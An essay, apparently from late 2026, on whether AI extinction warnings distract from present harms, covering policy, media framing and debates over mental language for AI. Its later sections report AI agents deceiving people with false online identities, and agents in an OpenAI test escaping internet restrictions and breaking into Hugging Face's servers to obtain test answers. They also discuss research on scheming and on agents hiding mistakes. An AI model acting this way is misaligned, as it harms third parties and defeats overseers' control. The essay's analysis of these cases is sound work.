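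The extinction headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But participants still considered present harms more likely than extinction.

Participants read five headlines and filled in a questionnaire, which is very different from hearing about extinction for weeks. They also rated each danger on its own scale, which can hide a change in priorities, just as it can with blame. Someone who is equally worried about two things may still write to her senator about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi had some participants also rank outcomes, but they tested the distraction claim with the ratings. Freire and colleagues treat the result as evidence about individuals and say it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

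Until recently, extinction warnings held less public attention than the claim that they distract from present harms suggests. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings hadn't produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the story with their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised public concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. Ten months later, a post about extinction drew more than 115 million views, though viewing a post takes less commitment than joining a campaign.

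### Money, headlines and hearing time

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is more plausible for institutions than for readers, because newspapers have limited space and committees have limited time. It is also harder to test for institutions, because the result depends on what researchers count.

Suppose a newspaper ran ten AI stories a month in 2022, including one about extinction, and now runs 40, including 15 about extinction. Stories on other AI topics have fallen from 90% of its AI coverage to about 63%, but their number has risen from nine a month to 25. A critic could cite the lower percentage as evidence of crowding out, and a risk researcher could cite the higher number as evidence against it. Deciding between them would require an estimate of what the newspaper would have printed without the extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues raise the same difficulty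 about investment. They think the simpler explanation for hype and extinction warnings growing together is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development then made more people worry.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), of the University of Fribourg and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argue that extinction talk already steers policy. They assume that when a society gives attention to one future, it has less for other things. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

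These examples show that people who fear extinction gained influence, but they don't show that anyone else lost it. At least some lawmakers had heard the critics. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties for systems used in hiring and credit. In Britain, a House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

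Bareis and colleagues also cite SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have made companies test their most powerful models and accept legal liability for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to that fight. In this case, people who feared catastrophe sought testing and liability rules much like those the critics want for other dangers, and companies helped defeat the bill.

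Bareis and colleagues' review of academic papers supports the critics better than these policy examples do. They searched two large databases of journals in September 2024 and read 81 papers on AI and existential risk. Almost none discussed who owns the systems, where the chips and money come from, or what regulators might do. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities simply grow.

One exception, by Leggett, compares an AI beyond human control to a "corporate market machine" that already manipulates people for profit. Bareis and colleagues admit that other critical voices may publish outside the journals they searched. Risk researchers may do so too. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, make their demands on governments in a book.

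### Bernie Sanders and the runaway train

In the spring of 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career on workers' rights, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The speakers included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and the AI researcher David Krueger. In May, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* and criticized them with Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University.

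Maréchal objected to the speakers' comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. She said nobody talks about nuclear weapons as if they had agency, because everyone understands that humans decide how many to make and whether to use them. In her view, the panel attributed all the agency to an imaginary future being and left out the people who build, deploy and profit from AI.

This fits Krueger's remark that building superintelligence would be like "summoning an alien species", but not Sanders's statement that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Krueger also told the audience that AI companies were deliberately making their systems autonomous. Bender noticed that Krueger seemed to hold the companies accountable, and thought this made his message more insidious because it could win over someone like Sanders, who already distrusts those companies.

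Hanna's complaint about Krueger was more specific. A system that acts on its own can do much more damage if somebody connects it to a power grid or lets it decide on benefits, and managers and officials across the country make those decisions. Blaming only the company that built the system understates the responsibility of the people who installed it. Bender also doubted the idea of a treaty, because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. But governments have already made such promises in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer by restricting what private chemical manufacturers can produce.

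Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing before returning to extinction. But Maréchal had recently attended a press conference Sanders held with union leaders and, apart from a few remarks about doom, agreed with what was said about jobs. Sanders also discussed billionaires' motives and job losses with the writer Naomi Klein and the congressman Ro Khanna, according to Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein, Bernie Sanders, and Ro Khanna Roundtable Explores Future of AI*. So he seems to have added extinction to his older concerns without dropping them, although every panel takes time he could have spent on something else.

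Sanders told his audience that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the existential threat. Bender and Hanna pointed out that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums had been entirely about it. The other eight were about other subjects.

Maréchal also said that effective altruists are putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Donors who fear extinction might never have paid for research on data workers, so their money may not take funding away from anyone. But the number of jobs advising members of Congress is limited. If a foundation pays for someone who worries about superintelligence to fill one, a specialist in discrimination can't have it.

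### A resignation and who counted as an expert

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

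According to Insider.gr's Greek-language report *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he also wrote that his colleagues called the current period "crunchtime" and the "endgame". He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but he also thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans unless governments intervened or all the companies slowed down together.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence. Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Victoria Derbyshire, presenting the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, answered "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told her that this estimate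 was "not unreasonable".

The same day, Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety in his four months there. He worried about where competition would lead, and about models that now recognise when someone is testing them.

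According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), politicians and executives responded within a week. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't rush legislation. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Bareis and colleagues had cited Musk's alliance with Trump as perhaps the most striking case of extinction thinking reaching political power, but that thinking hadn't persuaded Trump.

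Bender complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She said journalists treated people from the industry as authorities and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wanted many kinds of expertise to counter technology companies' growing power. Prospect's writer was also dismayed that so few journalists asked why a junior researcher's opinion should count for so much.

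Coxon was well placed to report what people at two leading companies believe and how they talk about it. He had also seen how the models behave in tests, which is relevant to whether companies can control them. His testimony is much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, which depends on how governments would respond to a crisis and how quickly factories could automate. Training language models doesn't teach anyone about either. Hubinger's 10% is more useful as a statement of what he fears than as a measurement. His claim that Anthropic has no plan carries more weight because it concerns his own job.

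Bender's complaint would be stronger with a count of whom journalists interviewed that month and what they asked. Critics did appear on television. On 3 September, Amanpour and Company (2026) invited Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute to explain the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But that incident had already happened, and Bender objects to journalists asking insiders about the future and giving their answers the authority of science.

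### Three bills in Congress

If extinction talk moves responsibility from builders to machines, we would expect laws written in response to it to require little of builders. By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

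| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | A company would need approval before it released an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

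All three place duties on the companies, even the mildest, the FRONTIER Act. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the act's July version would have made developers of the largest models publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would also help the supplier whose server an AI agent broke into while tidying up files. Because the rule covers unintended actions, the developer could no longer rely much on arguing that the break-in was unforeseeable. The draft act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, although most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

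Some of the other bills have names that suggest a machine with a will of its own. Two congressmen announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Despite its name, the bill would have a federal agency write guidelines on how organisations should track AI agents, monitor them and verify who built them. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a plan to ban companies from developing superintelligence.

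The critics have a better case about what the bills leave out. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent would do little for someone whose application for a flat is rejected by biased software, or for a worker who labels violent images for a few cents each. The bills target the danger lawmakers heard about most in September. But Colorado weakened its rules on discrimination in May, months before Coxon resigned, so extinction talk isn't the only obstacle to laws on present harms.

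The proposals also became less favourable to the industry over the year. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released in June. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. Two industry associations supported the draft, while groups including Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, questioned the override. None of the December proposals overrides stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues call remarkable. The alarm in September probably contributed, but the Hugging Face break-in, which had already worried lawmakers in the summer, may have contributed too.

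### Who gains from the warnings

In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI executives' warnings of catastrophe are misleading, and he calls the practice "doom trolling". Such warnings advertise a product's power. They could also bring the companies influence, since a legislator who believes that only a few people understand a dangerous technology will want those people to help write the rules.

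The rules might then favour the companies that helped write them. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The small company may have to close or sell itself to the large one.

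Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting small companies. The June draft covered only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the smaller company in the example would pay nothing. The cost would fall on firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which extinction talk supposedly helps. A licensing requirement could also keep one of their products off the market.

Companies' actions on particular laws are better evidence of their interests than executives' speeches. OpenAI asked for licensing in general and then opposed SB 1047. A company can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer one mild federal law to several strict state laws. Swoboda and colleagues add that OpenAI's restrictive agreements with employees discouraged them from discussing any kind of harm. A company using extinction as a distraction would have let staff discuss that risk freely and discouraged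 them only from discussing other harms.

Companies can also be sued for supporting a slowdown. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

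The lawsuit is awkward for both sides of the argument about motives. If warnings were only good publicity, executives would have little reason to take this legal risk. But rivals often profit from agreeing to compete less, which is why competition law exists. If all four companies trained new models more slowly, each could spend less on computing and keep selling its current models. The public might gain too, so a slowdown isn't a bad idea just because it would save the companies money.

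Executives also use their warnings to explain why they keep developing AI. In July 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other leading figures signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Insider.gr, they said the world might need the option of buying time, but that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. This argument moves responsibility away from the company, though not onto the machine, by suggesting that its rivals would go fast anyway. There is some truth in that, but each rival can make the same argument.

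Coxon told Axios that the industry was sometimes excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that people could use this paranoia to justify pressing ahead.

Gebru is also suspicious of talk about rivalry between countries. In a CNN interview with Paula Newton in late 2026, which Fakti.bg summarises, she said that presenting AI mainly as a matter of national security doesn't help society. She argued that talk of future autonomous machines and geopolitical competition draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies. It can also take decisions about AI out of public debate. She reminded viewers that "we all have the ability to act."

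National security may draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. Officials can keep a military programme secret, and they can dismiss a demand for testing by saying it would help China. A warning about extinction at least gives the public a chance to object.

### Whether people can worry about both

Most of this argument assumes that present harms and extinction are different problems. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She calls a risk "decisive" if it involves a sudden catastrophe, such as a superintelligence taking control. An "accumulative" risk builds up from smaller harms, which weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

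Suppose nobody has built a superintelligence, but forged videos make people distrust every recording, automated fraud makes them distrust their banks, and a few companies run the software in most hospitals and power stations. A country could survive any one of these problems. But if a cyberattack then cut off the electricity, officials might be unable to convince anybody of what had happened or what to do, and hospitals that share the same software might all fail at once.

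*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes a similar approach. It traces how today's systems could add to dangers that existed before AI, and notes that AI could also help people deal with them. On either view, limiting disinformation or the power of a few companies also reduces existential risk, so a foundation that cares only about extinction would have a reason to fund research like Gebru's.

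The critics may not want this alliance. Discrimination is worth stopping whether or not it leads to the collapse of civilisation, and campaigners are worse off if people will listen only once a wrongful arrest has been connected to the end of the world. An accumulation of harms is also a scenario about the future, and it is easier to imagine it causing misery than extinction. Making society more robust also might not prevent the sudden loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

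Still, many experts worry about dangers from both lists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that concerned them most for the years up to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Gilardi, who ran the headline experiments with Hoes, says in a University of Zurich press release that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

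Some policies would address both present harms and the risk of extinction. A whistleblower law would protect an engineer who finds that a model discriminates or that it cheats on safety tests. Independent auditors can check for both faults, and mandatory incident reports would have informed the public about both the Hugging Face break-in and errors in patients' notes. Other policies address only one concern. Limiting the size of new models wouldn't help a man whom police arrest because of a bad face match, and a ban on face-matching software wouldn't make superintelligence any safer. Lawmakers who have time for only one kind of policy will have to choose, and when the September alarm began, the House had one week of work left before its election break.

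Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan propose a way to make that choice less stark in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving fast, but think AI will transform society only as quickly as people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

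A hospital that can still treat patients when its software fails is safer from an ordinary bug, a criminal and an AI agent that nobody can stop. Its managers can buy a generator and keep paper records without deciding which of these threats is most likely. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no such preparation would hold against a system much cleverer than the people who made it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will produce superintelligence. If it does so within a few years, institutions may not have time to adapt.

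## When are words such as "wants" and "decides" accurate?

Bender and Inie would reserve "wants" and "decides" for beings that have minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a less strict test in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He imagines playing chess against a computer and compares three ways of predicting its next move.

One way to predict a chess computer's move is to treat the computer as a physical object and trace the electricity through its circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work. In the design stance, the player reads the program and works out what its instructions will produce. Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way. So a sensible player ignores the circuits and the code, and asks what a strong player would do in the computer's position. In this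 approach, called the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as if it had goals (such as checkmate) and beliefs (about where the pieces are), and expects the move that best serves those goals.

Suppose a chess player carelessly puts her queen where the computer's bishop can take it for free. She can tell at once that she is about to lose it, without having read the program, by reasoning that the computer wants to win and can see her queen. She has no other way to predict this before the computer moves.

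Dennett doesn't claim that the chess computer really has beliefs. He says people can call them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", since the predictions are the same either way. He also makes no claim about whether the computer is conscious. He adds that anyone can refuse to think about the computer this way, but they should then expect to lose to it.

On this view, a mental word is justified if it predicts behaviour better than the practical alternatives do. Many mental words fail this test. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm adds nothing, because "it turns on the heating below 19 degrees" already predicts everything it does. "The chess computer hates losing" also fails, because it predicts no move that "it wants to win" doesn't. Dennett says something similar about creatures on a distant planet. An explorer could credit them with goals and information, which he calls "conceptually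 innocent anthropomorphizing", without supposing that they share any of our pleasures or foibles.

The intentional stance can also give bad predictions, because people who use it assume that the system is well designed for its goal. Early chatbots could write a decent essay about a poem and then miscount the letters in one of its words. Someone who thought of the chatbot as an educated person would never have expected that mistake, though it might have been predictable from the fact that a language model receives text as tokens and not as letters.

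### The octopus on the cable

Dennett asks only whether a description predicts behaviour, whereas Bender asks what a system could have learned from the material its developers gave it. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the connection between those marks or sounds and what somebody intends to communicate.

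In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

This works for a while because much conversation is routine. When the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can get by with a reply like "Cool idea, great job!" But then a bear attacks her, and she urgently asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't work out a useful answer because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. If the islander survives, she finds out that she hasn't been talking to her friend.

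The argument grew out of a 2018 quarrel on Twitter, which the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts, and people have been replying to it ever since. Some philosophers say that words can refer to things the speaker couldn't recognise. Hilary Putnam admitted in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was still talking about elms, because he had the word from a community that included people who could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words might refer in the same way. This would give the octopus's message about bears a meaning, though it wouldn't help the octopus say anything useful about them.

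Another reply is that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in the case of language models. Somebody blind from birth can learn entirely from what people say that scarlet is closer to pink than to green, and can use these words sensibly. Bender and Koller could answer that this person already has a language, a body and a life among other people, whereas the octopus has only the messages on the cable.

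There is also experimental evidence that a system can learn more than which symbols tend to follow which. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. They could still work out from the model's internal numbers which squares each side occupied. When they changed those numbers, the model produced moves that suited the changed board. Othello is an easy case, however, because the list of moves determines the board, whereas the islanders' messages leave out nearly everything about bears.

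The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the behaviour itself more seriously. As Freire and colleagues summarise their view, the impression of talking to somebody soon wore off with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, but lasts through long conversations with today's models. Freire and colleagues object that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more convincing performance might only strengthen the illusion.

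The simplest reply is that the argument no longer applies to AI products. Bender and Koller aimed it at systems trained solely to predict text. Companies now also train models on images, people's ratings and whether the code they write runs, all of which connect the text to something outside it. The thought experiment can't show how much connection meaning requires, because its octopus had none.

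### What "only a parrot" can mean

Someone who calls a language model "only a parrot" may be saying that it isn't conscious, that it doesn't understand what it writes, or that there are useful things it will never be able to do. People easily move from one of these claims to another, and the octopus example shows why. The octopus can't help because it doesn't understand the word "bear", which reflects the expectation that a lack of understanding would sooner or later show up as a lack of ability.

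In an appendix to their paper, Bender and Koller had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, complete the sentence "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that any model trained purely on text would fail too. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, was also trained only on text, but it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few examples.

Later evidence has counted heavily against the claim about ability. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann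 Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the next day that both the statement and the proof were correct. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported that week that researchers using AI had settled hundreds of other long-standing open problems since September.

Alpöge credits Claude with some of the ideas behind the proof, in an account that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge began with two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and he says it made a suggestion about the central construction that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. He works for the company that sells Claude, which is a reason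 to discount his enthusiasm somewhat, but the proof checkers don't rely on it.

Bender told TIME that expecting a machine-learning system to learn "stuff that's not in its training data" is "expecting magic". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not in any system's training data. Claude probably recombined ingredients that were, but human mathematicians also recombine what they have read. If Bender's remark allows for recombination, it no longer rules out any particular achievement.

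The success may still be narrower than it looks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond areas like mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky sees much the same limit but is alarmed, because he expects the methods to work for anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes making AI better at building AI.

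### Why a proof doesn't show understanding

In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman makes fun of people who fall back on talking about a financial bubble once "it's just a silly parrot" stops working as an argument. The parrot argument no longer holds as a claim about ability. But Bender can accept the proof and still deny that Claude understands it.

Mathematics is the subject in which Bender and Koller's octopus, which learns language only from messages on a cable, should do best. A Lean proof is valid because of how its symbols are arranged, so software can check it without understanding what a prime number is. The octopus has never encountered a bear, but it isn't missing a similar encounter with numbers, because they don't exist outside mathematics in that way. So a critic can say that Claude has shown how far form alone can go. On Bender and Koller's definition, understanding requires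 a link to what somebody means to communicate, and no proof could demonstrate that link.

Other people mean something more practical by "understanding", such as being able to use an idea in a new setting, notice when it fails and explain it. By that standard, Claude appears to understand a good deal of number theory, because finding a proof, unlike the mechanical work of checking one, requires choosing among ideas at every stage. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof. The proof is correct even if Claude doesn't fully understand it either.

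Consciousness is even harder to infer from what a system can do. Dennett's chess computer beat people without anyone having to decide whether it felt anything, and the same would be true of a machine that solved harder problems. There is no agreed theory of which abilities require experience, so neither a list of solved problems nor a silly mistake can show whether Claude has any.

Most arguments about extinction depend only on the claim about ability, as the neutrally worded version showed. And someone who thinks Claude understands number theory can still blame Anthropic for whatever Claude does.

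### Chimpanzees and scheming

Some of the sharpest criticism of mental language has come from people who study AI systems. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A system is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They found that researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits, relied on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what they were looking for.

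The chimpanzee Washoe once saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird". She may have coined a name for the swan, or simply signed "water" on seeing water and "bird" on seeing a bird. One sighting isn't enough to tell which. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences, but after going through the videotapes he concluded that Nim had mostly been copying signs the teachers had just made.

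Readers can make the same mistake with an AI system's written reasoning. Suppose a model writes that it had better not mention something, and then leaves it out of a report. The model may be concealing it, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story, having trained on thousands of novels in which characters conceal things. Rao warns that an agent's monologue is not a transparent transcript of the computation behind it. Freire and colleagues call the temptation to make this mistake "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds.

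Bender is harsher. On her podcast, she and the computer scientist Ali Alkhatib discussed a Google DeepMind paper in which researchers looked for signs that models might intentionally deceive people. The page for the episode, *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (Bender and Hanna, 2024), calls the paper bad science and its claims wild speculation.

Lujain Ibrahim of Oxford and Myra Cheng of Stanford object instead that human comparisons limit what researchers think of trying. For *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025), they applied a version of Cheng's pronoun test to more than 200,000 summaries of computer science papers. The share with at least one sentence using human-like language rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% at the end of 2024. Among papers on language models, it reached 48%. A summary counts if it has just one such sentence, and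 the test doesn't distinguish language that implies thinking from language that implies only acting, so these figures are better evidence of the trend than of how many researchers believe in machine minds.

Ibrahim and Cheng's examples are more persuasive than the count. Developers usually divide text into pieces that look natural to people, but models that work on raw bytes handle misspellings better. Developers also have models "think" step by step in English, although a model can instead pass its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Ibrahim and Cheng admit that step-by-step reasoning came from an analogy with people and was a great success, but they want researchers to stop treating the analogy as the only source of ideas. A risk researcher would have reason to hesitate over the wordless version, because people overseeing a model would lose the imperfect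 record of its reasoning that they can read now.

Companies use looser language than either of these papers discusses. Describing an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic wrote that "Even Claude was surprised by its own finding" and that Claude had been sceptical at first. If this means that the model marked its result as probably wrong and then rechecked it, Anthropic could have said so, and readers would have learned something about how far to trust the model's judgement. Alpöge's remark that Claude "danced" is less of a problem, since nobody will take it literally.

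### How a word like "deceives" could earn its place

Researchers who use these words can reply, roughly as Dennett does, that they define a word by a pattern of behaviour and then look for that pattern. Peter Park and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, count a system as deceptive if it systematically leads people to false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require the system to have an inner life, and a system can fail to meet it.

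Suppose a tester suspects that an agent hides its mistakes and gives it the same task 200 times. In half of the runs, the agent loses points for any error the reviewer sees, and in the other half there is no penalty for errors. If mistakes are missing from 30% of the reports in both halves, the agent is just careless in its reporting. If they are missing from 60% of the reports when errors are penalized and 5% when they aren't, "it hides mistakes when they would lose it points" predicts what the agent will do next, and "it writes incomplete reports" doesn't. (The numbers are invented.) Summerfield and colleagues found that much of the work on scheming lacked this kind of comparison, which would also have helped with Nim.

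Another reply is that part of the complaint is out of date. In 2025 it was reasonable to say that researchers had set up artificial situations and then read too much into the results. But in August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents under test had done sustained and potentially harmful things to real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used false online identities to press a volunteer to accept harmful code, but the volunteer refused. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that it had never seen autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

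"Deception" seems the right word for that case. Inventing supporters is hard to explain except as a way to get the code accepted, and someone who saw it that way would have known to expect more pressure after a refusal. However, a single case can show that an agent is capable of something, but not how often agents do it or what triggers it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, told three ways

In the most discussed case of the year, OpenAI (2026) tested how good its models were at breaking into computer systems. It prompted them to try in an isolated environment, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. More than 1,200 agents were eventually involved. They got out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for others, where they obtained the answers to the test.

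A version with the AI as the doer might read:

> AI agents escaped from a test, decided to attack another company and broke into its servers to steal the answers.

Much of the coverage is similar. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) wrote that the models had "autonomously decided to hack another company". The sentence is accurate, but it leaves out who ran the test, what they asked for and what they switched off.

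With only people and firms as doers, it becomes:

> While testing how well its products could attack computers, OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers and took the answers to its own test.

Gebru wanted something like this. According to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026), she complained that the press was talking about "'rogue' models and such, not what OpenAI just did", and said she would have expected somebody to go to prison. But this version makes it sound as if OpenAI broke in deliberately. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the company had tried to keep them off the internet. The agents also got into OpenAI's own internal systems, which the company is unlikely to have ordered.

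A version with both takes longer:

OpenAI prompted its AI models to attack computer systems in a test, with some of its usual safeguards off. It restricted their internet access, but without being told to, they found a way round the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the test answers. OpenAI staff had noticed agents going online without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June, and they let the test continue after the alert.

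The details about the staff come from OpenAI's later technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. They are the most useful facts in the story for holding the company to account, and OpenAI didn't publish them until late August. Even this longer account omits who approved the test and why the people on call thought it could continue.

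Making OpenAI the subject of a sentence doesn't necessarily show what the company did. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying, "We had a significant security incident". His sentence presents the incident as something that happened to the company, much as "I had a cold" describes something that happened to the speaker.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which warns about extinction from AI, made a comparison that Gebru might have liked. He asked people to imagine a chemical company announcing that a potent new product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. People would still blame the company, even though the product is the grammatical subject of "had eaten".

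### Which words the agents had earned

In the third version, the agents broke in "apparently to get the answers". Olson (2026) would object to that phrase because it gives them a purpose. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson criticises reports that the agents "wanted" an answer key, arguing that AI systems have no wants and that such language distracts from OpenAI's failures. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose post about "civilizations" of agents provoked Olson's column, told his critics that he saw no value in refusing "the language of intention, motivation and collaboration" for behaviour that is hard to make sense of without it.

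Patel's defence works for some of his words. If the agents "were trying to get the answers", we would expect them to look for another way when one was blocked, and they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face if the answers had been somewhere else. If they "wanted freedom", we would expect them to stay out once they had the answers, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that they did. OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. That word also describes a mental state, but it is fairly well justified.

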